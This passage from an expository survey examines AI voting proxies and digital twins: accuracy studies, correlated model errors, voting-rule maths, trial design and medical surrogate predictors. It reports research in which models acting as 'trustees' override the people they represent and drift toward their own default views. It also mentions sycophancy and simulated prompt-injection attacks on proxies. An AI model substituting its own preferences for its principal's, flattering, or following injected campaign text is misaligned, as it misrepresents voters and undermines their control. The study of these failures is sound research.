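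Participants were most enthusiastic about agents taking part in technical discussions, followed by agents arguing better than they could and contributing to more policies than they had time for. Their greatest worry was that people would manipulate the system to gain undue influence, and about 80 per cent were moderately or extremely worried about this. Bias and a loss of diversity were the next greatest worries. One participant wrote that the agent had accurately reflected their priorities, while another felt that theirs had been "steamrolled".

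In the same paper, 5,947 simulated discussions give some support to the worry about influence. They used invented people, but the agents and drafting process were similar. An invented person's preferences had more effect on the final budget if they told their agent to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state its preferences in numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than any of the four other models. Two people with equally faithful agents could therefore have unequal influence because one chose a different model or wrote a pushier instruction.

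In an earlier attempt, the agents wrote a policy statement instead of dividing a budget, and they agreed so quickly that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. Real people with different views would probably have disagreed more. The researchers switched to budgets because money spent on one priority can't be spent on another, which forces the agents to disagree.

### What happens when the agent judges the voter's interests

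All the agents described so far were supposed to follow people's views. *From Delegates to Trustees* tested what changes when an agent instead decides what is good for the voter. The MIT researchers used GPT-4o to generate biographies of 100 fictional Americans with varied backgrounds, and four models then voted on behalf of each one.

As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how much a yes and a no would each benefit the person, on a scale from 0 to 100. One version asked for an estimate for each of six five-year periods and combined them:

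value of a vote = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

Here u₀ is the benefit in the first five years, u₁ the benefit in the next five, and so on. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The agent votes for whichever answer has the higher value. Another version weighed one short-term estimate against one long-term estimate.

Suppose a model estimates that a yes to the road charge is worth 40 to Marta at first, while her customers get used to it, and 60 in each later period, and that a no is worth 55 at first and 50 in each later period. If α is 1, a yes is worth 340 and a no 305, so the trustee votes yes. If α is 0.2, a yes is worth about 55 and a no about 67, so it votes no. The estimates are the same in both cases, so her vote depends on α, which Marta may never have seen.

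The researchers also asked each model for its own view, without giving it a biography. These default views leaned liberal on contested policies such as immigration and universal healthcare. The table shows how often a model's votes on contested policies matched its default view, first when it acted as a delegate and then when it acted as a trustee that put most weight on the long term. The figures for groups are averages across the four models.

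| Contested policies | Delegate | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican profiles | 19% | 62% |
| Independent profiles | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic profiles | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

As trustees, all four models moved towards their own default. The gap between votes cast on behalf of Democratic and Republican profiles shrank from 73 points to 24. Average support for increasing immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent.

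The other half of the experiment covered five topics where experts largely agree, including vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food. Acting as a trustee generally moved the models' votes closer to the experts' position. The models' default views already matched that position on all five topics, so the experiment can't show whether the trustees were following the evidence or, once again, the default. Telling these apart would require a topic on which the default view differs from the experts' position.

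Because the voters were invented, nobody can check whether the delegates predicted them correctly or whether the trustees served their interests. The size of the shift is also uncertain, because models tend to exaggerate how closely people's opinions follow their ideology. A generated Republican may oppose a liberal policy more reliably than real Republicans do, which would make the delegate's 19 per cent too low and the shift too large. The finding that trustees lean towards the model's default is less exposed to this problem, since it appeared in all four models, but it still needs testing on real people.

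### An asset manager's voting system

The word "proxy" has an older meaning in company law, where asset managers hold shares for their clients and vote on thousands of proposals a year, usually with advice from firms such as ISS and Glass Lewis. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that JPMorgan's asset management business is replacing these firms with an internal AI platform called Proxy IQ. The platform is meant to manage US voting, analyse data for more than 3,000 annual meetings and give recommendations to portfolio managers.

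Proxy IQ, JPMorgan's internal AI platform, is the closest to routine use of the systems described here that serve particular shareholders or members. JPMorgan planned to start using it in the 2026 season of annual meetings, according to Winston & Strawn's *A Turning Point for Proxy Advisors* (2026). It will cover all aspects of US voting, according to a company memo described in ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform*. The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes With Its Feet on Proxy Advisors* describes it as a source of data that guides managers' votes, which suggests that people still make the decisions.

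Proxy IQ is not a digital twin of each client. J.P. Morgan Asset Management states on its *Investment stewardship* page that it votes according to its reasonable judgement of clients' long-term interests, which makes the firm a trustee. The MIT experiment raises the question of whether the platform's recommendations lean towards a model's default, which an outsider can't easily answer. The firm publishes guidelines and a voting record, but it does not appear to have published figures on how often Proxy IQ's recommendation differed from the manager's final vote, or on the platform's accuracy.

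### Planned delegates for a blockchain's members

The Near Foundation oversees NEAR, a blockchain whose members can vote on how it is run. Few do, as is common in such organisations. Cointelegraph reported that the foundation was developing AI delegates, also called digital twins, that would learn a member's preferences and vote accordingly. The first versions would resemble chatbots, later ones would represent large groups, and only the last stage would give each member their own delegate.

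NEAR's own governance forum describes more modest work. According to an update from House of Stake, the body through which members vote, a contributor was studying its contracts to build an assistant that might summarise proposals and make recommendations. A post under the House of Stake name also announces a research partnership with Stanford OpenLab, whose prototypes would go to the community for evaluation. These are plans and early explorations, and the forum shows no sign of a personal delegate that casts binding votes. NEAR does not appear to have published fidelity data, which is unsurprising for a system still in development.

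### Chatbots that recommend a party

Chatbots already give voting advice, although their developers did not build them to vote on users' behalf. Before the Dutch election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok (Al Jazeera, *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns*, 2025). It compared their advice with that of Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established online tools that match users' answers on policy statements with the parties' positions.

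The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reported in its press release *AP warns* (2025) that the same two parties, the far-right PVV and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, came out on top in more than 56 per cent of cases, whatever the user asked the chatbots. For one chatbot, the share was above 80 per cent.

A high share for those two parties would not be a fault by itself if most of the test users were closest to them. The stronger evidence of a fault is that, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025), the chatbots almost never recommended some other parties, including the Christian Democrats (CDA) and the farmers' party BBB, even when the user's positions matched theirs perfectly. A voter with moderate or unusual views would have had a good chance of being recommended the wrong party. Digital twins are similarly less accurate for people whose answers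 are far from the average.

The authority's figures are the only independent measurements of any system described here, whether in use or planned. They measure advice from general chatbots, though, and a proxy with a long record of its owner's views might do better. The comparison also treats the online tools' match as the right answer, although voters weigh candidates, coalitions and past performance as well as policy.

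Better information about the voter would not fix every such error. Andrew Hall, interviewed in *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy* (Gilson, 2026), describes a test of voting advice in Japan in which all the models told users with left-of-centre views to vote for the Communist Party. He explains that Japan's major news outlets block AI models from their content, while the party runs a large newspaper with open archives. The models had a rough description of the user's views, but most of the material they could access about the parties came from one of those parties.

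## How individual errors change a collective result

Election results depend on vote totals, so a proxy's mistake on one person's vote can cancel a mistake on another's. Even if proxies misrepresent a quarter of their owners, they may still produce the right winner. This depends mainly on whether their errors favour one side and whether many proxies make the same ones.

### Errors that cancel out

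Suppose every proxy votes as its owner would with probability a, whichever side the owner is on. If p is the share of voters who favour a measure, then

expected yes share = a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p)

The first term counts supporters whose proxies are right, and the second counts opponents whose proxies are wrong. Subtracting the no share from the yes share gives a simpler formula:

expected margin = (2a − 1) × true margin

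The combined twins at Stanford had an accuracy close to 0.73, though their questions often had more than two answers. If a = 0.73, the margin is multiplied by 0.46, so a majority of 55 to 45 becomes about 52.3 to 47.7. The expected winner is unchanged, even though 27 per cent of the votes are wrong.

The narrower margin can still change a decision. If 65 per cent of voters favour a constitutional amendment that needs 60 per cent to pass, these proxies would give it about 56.9 per cent, and it would fail.

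### Errors that lean one way

Proxies may well be more accurate for one side than the other. Suppose 45 per cent of voters truly favour a measure, and proxies are right for 80 per cent of supporters but only 65 per cent of opponents. In an electorate of 10,000, the expected votes are:

| Voters | Proxies voting yes | Proxies voting no |
|---|---|---|
| 4,500 supporters | 3,600 | 900 |
| 5,500 opponents | 1,925 | 3,575 |
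| Total | 5,525 | 4,475 |

The measure passes with about 55 per cent, although most voters oppose it. Average accuracy is still about 72 per cent, so the two examples would look nearly the same in a study that reported only this figure. With these error rates, any measure that more than a third of voters support would be expected to pass.

Officials who knew both error rates could calculate true support from the proxies' votes. Proxies vote yes for 35 per cent of opponents and 80 per cent of supporters, so a yes vote of 55.25 per cent implies true support of (0.5525 − 0.35) ÷ (0.80 − 0.35) = 0.45. But to learn those rates, officials would have to ask a sample of voters about this particular measure. They would then be replacing the proxies' votes with a statistical estimate.

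### Why a larger electorate does not remove a shared error

These figures are expected values, and the actual count can differ from them by chance. If the proxies' errors are independent, meaning that one proxy's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely, chance matters less as the electorate grows. The table shows how often the wrong side would win in each example, counting a tie as half a win.

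| Voters | Errors cancel, 55% truly in favour | Errors lean towards yes, 45% truly in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 99.99% |
| 10,000 | Less than 0.001% | Practically 100% |

A larger electorate makes the right result almost certain in the first case and the wrong result almost certain in the second.

Proxies can also share errors that do not always lean the same way. A model might favour yes on one measure and no on the next, and so look unbiased over many ballots. On any single ballot, the variance of the average error is

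variance = σ² × [(1 − ρ) ÷ N + ρ]

where σ² is the variance of one proxy's error, N is the number of proxies and ρ is the correlation between any two proxies' errors. The first term in the brackets shrinks as N grows, but ρ does not. With a correlation of only 0.01, a million proxies average out their errors about as well as 100 independent ones. The wrong side would then win a 55 to 45 contest roughly 30 per cent of the time, however many people had proxies.

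Proxies that run on the same model can make the same mistakes for several reasons. The Columbia twins shared leanings on taxes and regulation, and a proposal like the one Hall wrote would expose every proxy that read it to the same manipulation. Voters could pick different models, as in Hidalgo's open marketplace, but models from different companies tend to fail together too.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, while the typical figure among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. More accurate models may not help, since *Correlated Errors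 in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more strongly correlated.

These tests mostly used questions with one right answer, so they don't show how strongly errors about voters' preferences correlate. They do suggest that even if voters could choose among providers, their proxies would be less independent than they appeared.

### Group errors behind an accurate total

Errors within a group can also lean in the same direction. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B predict how almost 11,000 Americans had voted in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections, using personas that gave each voter's race, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics. The models predicted around 85 per cent of individual votes correctly, though this is probably easier in a presidential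 election than on a new local measure. For some groups, the predicted Democratic share was still wrong by 10 percentage points or more.

Asking a model several times and taking its majority answer didn't reduce these errors, because a majority vote can't remove a mistake the model makes on every run. Instructing the model to be fair didn't help either, and could double the error for a group. Fairness in hiring often means treating groups alike, but groups of voters differ, so a model that evens out its predictions across groups misrepresents them.

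Removing information from the persona sometimes worked better. Removing gender reduced the largest error for a gender group by 42 per cent for Claude and 22 per cent for Llama, but removing race increased the average group error by more than 40 per cent. Neither change lowered individual accuracy, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the increase in group error.

### Virtual democracy

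When voters rank several options, the voting rule affects how much prediction errors change the result. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, studied systems in which software predicts each person's ranking and a voting rule combines the predictions. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that decides which organisation receives each food donation. Donors, recipients, volunteers and employees each made about 100 choices between pairs of possible recipients. The researchers used these choices to train a model of each person that could rank hundreds of recipients. The models predicted about 90 per cent of pairwise choices correctly.

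The theory assumes that each person has a true ranking and that the prediction is a noisy copy of it. The noise follows what statisticians call the Mallows model:

probability of a predicted ranking = φ^d ÷ Z

Here d is the number of pairs that the predicted ranking puts in the wrong order, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The amount of noise depends on φ. When φ is near 0, predictions are almost always perfect, and when it is 1, every ranking is equally likely. A prediction is much more likely to swap two neighbouring options than a person's first and last choices.

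Kahng and colleagues' main positive result is for the Borda count, which gives an option no points for last place on a ballot, one for second to last, and so on. They prove that if one option's average score is far enough above another's, the chance that prediction errors reverse their order falls exponentially as the number of voters grows. In their simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, reversals quickly became rarer as the gap between two options' scores widened.

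Kahng and colleagues' negative result covers voting rules that compare options in pairs and, whenever the pairwise results form a consistent order, rank the options in that order. Many well-known rules work this way, including those of Copeland, Kemeny and Schulze. They prove that, under these rules, there are elections with large true majorities in which prediction errors will probably change the ranking.

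An example modelled on their proof shows why. Suppose 100 residents rank ten projects. A group of 55 puts a tram first and a park second, while the other 45 put the park first and the tram last. If φ is 0.25, the proxies order the two projects correctly for 80 per cent of the first group, who rank them next to each other, and for nearly all of the second. The tram's majority of 55 to 45 then becomes an expected minority of 44 to 56. The noise model has no built-in preference for parks, but the errors favour the park because proxies are more likely to swap two projects that a person ranks close together.

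The Borda count avoids this reversal because the park already leads on the true rankings, by 845 points to 495. The park therefore wins even though 55 residents prefer the tram. That may be reasonable, since the others rank the tram last, but it depends on a judgement about which preferences should count for more, and a rule's resistance to prediction errors is not enough to justify that judgement.

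The positive result is of little use for a referendum. With only two options, the Borda count is the same as a majority vote. The proof also multiplies the probabilities of different voters' errors, which is valid only if those errors are independent, so the theorem does not cover a bias that all proxies inherit from one model.

The negative result describes a deliberately difficult case. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022) compared five voting rules in simulated elections and found Borda and Copeland the most robust, even though Copeland belongs to the family of rules covered by the negative result.

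### Proportional rules and absent voters

*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) tested voting rules on real ballots, most notably those from a 2023 participatory budget in Aarau, Switzerland. Residents had each distributed ten points among at least three of 33 projects. Six language models then filled in ballots for 505 of these residents, using survey answers about their background, politics and project preferences.

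The researchers compared the ballots pair by pair to see how often a person and a model preferred the same project. Consistency between people and models averaged under 6 per cent for the Aarau ballots, 28 per cent for a survey with five projects and 84.5 per cent for US presidential votes. The models' choices were also inconsistent when the ballot format changed, for example from choosing one project to distributing points. The models with reported figures were 71 to 76 per cent consistent across formats, compared with 97 per cent for people.

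The winning projects from the human and AI votes matched much better than the individual ballots did. Under two proportional voting rules, consistency averaged 69.9 per cent. It was lower under the standard "greedy" rule, which funds projects in order of popularity until the money runs out.

The method of equal shares, a proportional rule, divides the budget equally among voters. Each voter's share can pay only for projects that voter supported, and a project wins if its supporters' shares cover the cost. Cheap projects need few supporters, so they tend to keep winning even when many ballots are wrong. Equal shares also funds more projects than the greedy rule, which makes a match more likely. When the researchers compared equal numbers of winners, the reported advantage fell from 31.6 to 22.8 per cent.

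Majumdar and colleagues also report that 84 per cent of the winners under equal shares stayed the same when 80 per cent of voters abstained. Bad proxies are unlikely to change such a stable result, so agreement between the human and AI results is weak evidence that the proxies were good.

The researchers then tested whether proxies could make up for low turnout. They removed voters whose survey answers showed low political engagement, digital skills or trust in institutions, replaced some or all of them with AI, and calculated

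recovery = (consistency with proxies − consistency without) ÷ (1 − consistency without)

If absences reduce consistency with the full result to 0.60 and proxies raise it to 0.80, the recovery is 0.5, because the proxies restore half of the lost consistency. Recovery was greater for these voters than for voters removed at random, and about 7 per cent greater under proportional rules than under the greedy rule.

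However, the researchers knew what the "absent" residents wanted because those residents had all actually voted. People who don't vote may differ from them, and their proxies could also show the group errors that Qi and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, later found.

### A good estimate of the public

The Brazilian experiment is the clearest example of proxies helping to measure public opinion. Gudiño and colleagues calculated each proposal's win rate, the share of its comparisons in which volunteers chose it. They then used R², the square of the correlation, to measure how well a small sample reproduced the win rates of all 267 volunteers. For a 5 per cent sample, about 13 people, R² was about 30 per cent.

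The researchers fine-tuned language models on such a sample and had them predict the choices of about 50 more volunteers from demographic descriptions. Adding these predictions raised R² to about 75 per cent. With a 25 per cent sample, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points. The majority prediction of several models worked no better than single models. The researchers acknowledge that the results describe these volunteers, not Brazil's population.

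The gain is plausible because 13 people provide only a few comparisons for each of the 67 proposals. A language model can fill some of the gaps using what it has learned about which policies tend to be popular, and some of its errors about individuals cancel out.

The total can be correct even when many individual votes are wrong. Suppose 55 of 100 residents favour the road charge, and the proxies vote the wrong way for 20 supporters and 20 opponents. The result is still 55 to 45, but 40 people have had their votes counted for the other side. A city that only wants to know what residents think could publish the proxies' total as a poll, without casting anyone's vote.

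### The jury theorem

The calculations so far treat the result voters want as the right one. Another argument for democracy is that large groups make better decisions than small ones. *Aggregating Information by Voting* traces the statistical form of this argument to the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose one of two options is better, and each voter independently picks it with the same probability, above one half. Condorcet's jury theorem states that the probability of the majority picking the better option rises toward 1 as the number of voters grows.

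If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75 per cent of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98 per cent of the time. If each voter is right less than half the time, the majority in a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, doubt that proxies would preserve this benefit. They ask how the theorem would apply to language models and whether proxies would be as cognitively diverse as the people they represent. They also argue that democratic politics brings different kinds of knowledge into contact, which corrects mistakes and produces new proposals. Proxies that only extrapolate from people's existing preferences would miss much of this.

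Their doubt about the theorem is unproven, and whether it is justified depends on what kind of errors proxies make. Independent errors do limited damage. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time and each proxy copies its owner with probability 0.73, a proxy picks the better option with probability 0.5 + 0.46 × 0.1 = 0.546. A majority of 101 proxies is then right about 82 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for the voters themselves, but a majority of 1,001 proxies is right over 99 per cent of the time.

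Errors that proxies share are much worse than independent ones. Suppose each voter picks the better of two options with probability 0.6, and each proxy follows its model's default view a fifth of the time and otherwise copies its owner perfectly. If the default is wrong, a proxy picks the better option with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so a large electorate almost certainly gets it wrong. If the default is right, the probability is 0.48 + 0.2 = 0.68, and the electorate almost certainly gets it right. Millions of voters are therefore no more reliable than the one model whenever proxies follow the default more than a sixth of the time.

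Human voters don't judge independently either, because they read the same newspapers and listen to the same parties. Proxies would weaken the benefit only if they added more shared error than they removed. The correlations between models make this likely, but nobody seems to have measured it for voting proxies. The theorem also requires one option to be objectively better. It can therefore apply to whether a road charge would reduce traffic, but may not apply to whether drivers or taxpayers should pay for buses.

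Lazar and Manuali accept that accurate proxies could represent people's preferences more faithfully than politicians do, with no more effort from citizens, and they think the experiment is worth running. But they object to much more than inaccuracy. They argue that delegating politics to an agent takes away people's chance to develop civic virtue and to change their minds by engaging with those who disagree.

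### People who now abstain

A defender of proxies could reply that many people do not vote, and that an imperfect proxy for them would replace no vote rather than a considered one. Suppose half the electorate votes, and a measure is favoured by 40 per cent of voters and 70 per cent of non-voters. True support is 55 per cent, but the measure fails with 40 per cent of the vote. If the non-voters had proxies that were right 73 per cent of the time, whichever side their owners were on, the result would rise to 49.6 per cent. That is much closer to true support, although the measure would still narrowly fail. With 80 per cent accuracy, it would pass with 51 per cent.

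Proxies improve the result by representing people whose views differ from those of current voters. If 45 per cent of both the voting half and the absent half favour the measure, it correctly fails without proxies. Adding proxies that represent the absent half but make the one-sided errors described earlier would cause it to pass with 50.1 per cent.

People may also have good reasons to abstain. In the model in *Aggregating Information by Voting*, the presence of better-informed voters makes others more willing to abstain, and the resulting turnout is optimal even though the non-voters' information goes unused. A proxy that votes on behalf of someone who meant to leave the decision to better-informed people would override her choice. Majumdar and colleagues likewise limit their case to people who want to take part but face obstacles, and exclude those who abstain deliberately.

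The reply is strong for people who want to vote but can't easily do so, but there is little evidence on how accurately proxies would represent them. Qi and colleagues excluded non-voters because they had no votes to compare with the predictions. The Columbia twins were less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes, who in many countries are also less likely to vote.

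## What evidence should precede delegating a vote

A city could test voting proxies in a single ordinary referendum by recording the proxies' choices before the vote and then comparing them with the votes their owners cast. None of the trials described so far did this. Such a test would need no change to election law, because the proxies' votes would not count.

### A trial on a real ballot

Suppose the city recruits 2,000 residents, including Marta, before the vote on the road charge. The researchers preregister a plan that names the model, the prompts, the measures of success and the rules for excluding data, and they freeze every participant's record. When the official text appears, each proxy produces a yes, a no or a referral to its owner, along with a probability. The researchers seal these results until after polling day, so participants vote without seeing them.

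This order prevents some easy mistakes. The researchers can't drop an awkward measure afterwards or adjust the instructions until the scores improve. The proxy's answer can't influence its owner's, and the model can't have learned the result from its training text, because there is no result yet.

Because the ballot is secret, researchers have to rely on how participants say they voted. A private form filled in on the day of the vote would probably reduce false reports but not eliminate them. People may hide votes they find embarrassing, and twins also tend to give the socially acceptable answer, so the trial could overstate the twins' accuracy on sensitive ballot measures.

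| Test | Failure it would detect |
|---|---|
| Locked predictions of real, unseen votes | Accuracy that depends on familiar questions or selective reporting |
| Comparison with the commonest answer, the party line and demographics | A proxy that knows the public or a group but not its owner |
| Asking people the same question twice | Blaming the proxy for its owner's own inconsistency |
| Accuracy by group, and on votes against the owner's party | Stereotyping, and worse service for some voters |
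| Comparing stated confidence with results | Guesses presented as known preferences |
| Deleting or reversing the remark a proxy cites | Invented reasons |
| Changing cues while keeping the record fixed | Sycophancy |
| Ballot text written to mislead | Manipulation by campaigners |
| Repeat runs, later ballots and new model versions | Random votes, outdated records and unannounced changes |

The comparison should also include a simple statistical model fitted to the owner's past choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 of a person's decisions in a kidney allocation task, which improved their predictions of that person's other decisions little or not at all. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions was right 82 per cent of the time, or 76 per cent in a version that allowed for indecision. Ballot measures differ from one another more than these test cases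 did, so a fitted model may do worse on them. But without the comparison, a developer can't know whether the language model predicts the owner's choices any better than a simple model would.

Researchers should separately score a proxy on the votes its owner cast against their own party. A proxy that always followed the party line would get all of these wrong, so they help show whether the proxy uses other information about the person. Researchers should also report its accuracy on the owner's other votes, because a proxy that always opposed the party would get every vote against the party right.

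Because people vote only once in a referendum, researchers can test consistency by asking participants for their view of the measure two weeks before polling day and again just before it. Some of the change will be ordinary inconsistency, and some will come from the campaign. A proxy meant to serve for years needs retests at longer intervals. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways.

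The plan should also set the confidence level below which a proxy asks its owner. A developer who chooses this threshold after seeing the results can hide errors by claiming that the proxy would have asked its owner about those questions.

The city could test whether the proxies can be manipulated by inviting people to attack them. Gudiño-Rosero used data from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the United Kingdom to simulate prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that changes how a model behaves. The thesis examines how an attack's rhetoric and the balance of opinion affect its success, and tests a defence that combines an attack detector, structured records of people's opinions and further training. The simulated attacks targeted a system that writes consensus statements, so the defence still needs testing on proxies that vote. In the city's trial, attackers could rewrite a campaign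 statement within the usual rules, and the researchers would count how many proxies changed their vote. The most effective text matters more than the average one because every proxy reads the same ballot.

A new version of the model needs new tests even if its average accuracy stays the same. Two versions that are each right 80 per cent of the time could disagree on as many as 40 per cent of yes-or-no votes if they get different votes wrong. Developers should therefore run both versions on past ballots and report how many votes change.

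### Cheaper checks to run first

Some proxies would fail tests much simpler than voting in a referendum. Neumann and colleagues designed two quality checks to run before anyone pays for a large human survey.

One is logical consistency. In its weak form, described earlier, a model's "average person" must fall between its average man and its average woman. The strong form requires that one fixed mixture of men and women could explain the model's average answers to all the claims in a topic. If the answers imply a population that is 70 per cent female on one claim and 10 per cent on the next, they don't describe any single population. Only 19 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt passed this stronger test.

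The other check compares a model's answers with what informed people expect, which is that men and women will agree on the harmless control claims and differ on claims about abortion. None of the nine models met both expectations. When Neumann and colleagues instead compared the answers with a small human survey, the newer models tended to understate the differences between men and women on divisive topics.

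A system can pass one check and fail the other. After fine-tuning on human ratings of 40 claims, a version of GPT-3.5 met every expectation but passed the weak consistency test less often than the same model with an ordinary persona prompt.

These checks are easy to run and would eliminate some bad systems early, but they only test patterns across groups. A model could reproduce the gap between men's and women's opinions perfectly and still assign every opinion to the wrong person. The checks also don't cover calibration, sycophancy or manipulation. Neumann and colleagues present them as a first hurdle, after which a system may need further testing.

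A personal version would be easy to build. The developer could ask Marta's proxy about charges of three, five and ten euros, then reword the question to ask whether the city should reject the charge rather than adopt it. If the proxy supports ten euros but opposes five, or votes yes to both adopting and rejecting the charge, the developer has found a probable fault without taking any of Marta's time.

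### What eight correct votes out of ten can show

If Marta's proxy matches eight of her ten votes, it seems natural to call it 80 per cent accurate. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, shows how uncertain that figure is:

interval = [p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

Here p is the share of votes that match, n is the number of votes, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. These intervals contain the true accuracy about 95 per cent of the time if the votes are independent and equally hard to predict.

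| Matching votes | 95% interval for the proxy's true accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 40 of 50 | 67% to 89% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 77% to 82% |

A proxy that gets eight matches out of ten could be almost always right or no better than a coin toss. If 10,000 people each tested a proxy that chose by coin toss, about 547 of them would see at least eight matches.

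Marta would need about 85 votes, with her proxy right on 80 per cent of them, to show that it beats a rule that is right 70 per cent of the time. At six measures a year, that would take about 14 years. She could answer practice questions instead, but the result would depend on how closely they resemble real measures, and answering them would take much of the time the proxy was supposed to save.

Validating a system is easier than certifying one person's proxy, because a trial can pool results from many people. A trial with 2,000 participants and ten measures would yield 20,000 comparisons and a very precise estimate of average accuracy on those ten measures. It would provide much less information about accuracy on an eleventh, since the same model may be far less accurate on some measures than on others. Once a trial has enough participants, adding measures is more useful than adding people.

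A good average can also hide bad proxies. If three quarters of proxies are right 90 per cent of the time and the rest are no better than a coin toss, average accuracy is still 80 per cent. A quarter of participants then have a useless proxy, and the average doesn't show which ones.

The large trial helps to interpret Marta's small one. If accuracy varied in this way, eight matches out of ten would leave a 7 per cent chance that her proxy was only as accurate as a coin toss, and seven would leave a chance of about 40 per cent. A certificate based on ten votes could therefore be reasonable, but only after a large trial had shown how accuracy varies between people. Even then, one different vote would change that chance a great deal.

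### Relatives who predict a patient's wishes

Medicine has decades of experience with people who decide for others. When a patient can no longer make decisions, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a close relative. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes two standards a surrogate can follow. A surrogate using substituted judgment tries to choose what the patient would have chosen, as a delegate would, while one using the best-interests standard chooses what would be best for the patient, as a trustee would.

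Surrogates often mispredict the choices of the people they decide for. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, found that surrogates predicted patients' choices in hypothetical scenarios with 68 per cent accuracy. Surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies relevant to dementia, gives a median agreement of 71 per cent, with a range from 33 to 100 per cent.

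The evidence on whether prior discussion makes surrogates more accurate is mixed. The dementia review includes a study of 50 pairs in which discussion was associated with clearly higher accuracy. But *I Wish I Knew*, a paper on older couples, cites research in which discussion only made surrogates less likely to say they didn't know. A longer interview could have the same effect on a voting proxy, which is one more reason to check its confidence as well as its votes.

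Surrogates' accuracy also needs a baseline. In a separate study with the same main title, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs considered treatment for a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates matched patients 96 per cent of the time. But 97.5 per cent of the patients wanted the drug, so predicting "yes" for everyone would have been slightly more accurate. The study used a statistic called kappa to correct for this:

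kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the pairs would match if surrogates said yes just as often but knew nothing about their own patient. Here it is 95.1 per cent, which gives a kappa of only 0.18. In another scenario kappa was slightly below zero.

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler followed their 2006 review with *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), which tested a rule based on what most Americans want. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. It was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4 per cent. The scenarios were probably easier than average, but the result shows that a rule with no information about the individual can be as accurate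 as a close relative.

Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a "patient preference predictor" based on such population data in 2014, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. Critics objected that a prediction from demographics fails to respect the patient as an individual. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) by proposing a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own data, essentially a digital twin.

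*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), an early test of a related idea, used conventional machine learning models built on data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older people. The models predicted with up to 70.6 per cent accuracy whether a person would want resuscitation. Even the version that used only demographics was more accurate than the participants' partners.

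Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answer critics of their personalised patient preference predictor in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. Some critics doubt that language models are accurate enough. Others say that a small improvement over relatives would not justify the costs, or that a predictor used to overrule relatives should clearly outperform them. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects the predictor and proposes a different use of AI. Earp and colleagues reply that the alternative is a stressed relative who is often wrong, or nobody at all. They concede that their case would be strongest if the predictor were substantially more accurate.

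Part of their optimism rests on a weak comparison. They cite about 85 per cent accuracy for twins built from interviews, but this appears to be the Stanford experiment's normalised figure, not the share of answers the twins matched.

The comparison with medicine supports voting proxies less than it might seem to. An unconscious patient can't answer, so a prediction that is right 70 per cent of the time may be the best available. Marta can be reached by phone, so the medical argument applies to her only when she can't vote, or when asking her would be worse than a wrong vote.

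### The owner, a representative or no vote

Whether 70 per cent accuracy is good enough depends on what would happen without the proxy. If Marta would have voted herself, the right comparison is her own vote, and every mismatch is a loss she has to weigh against the time she saves.

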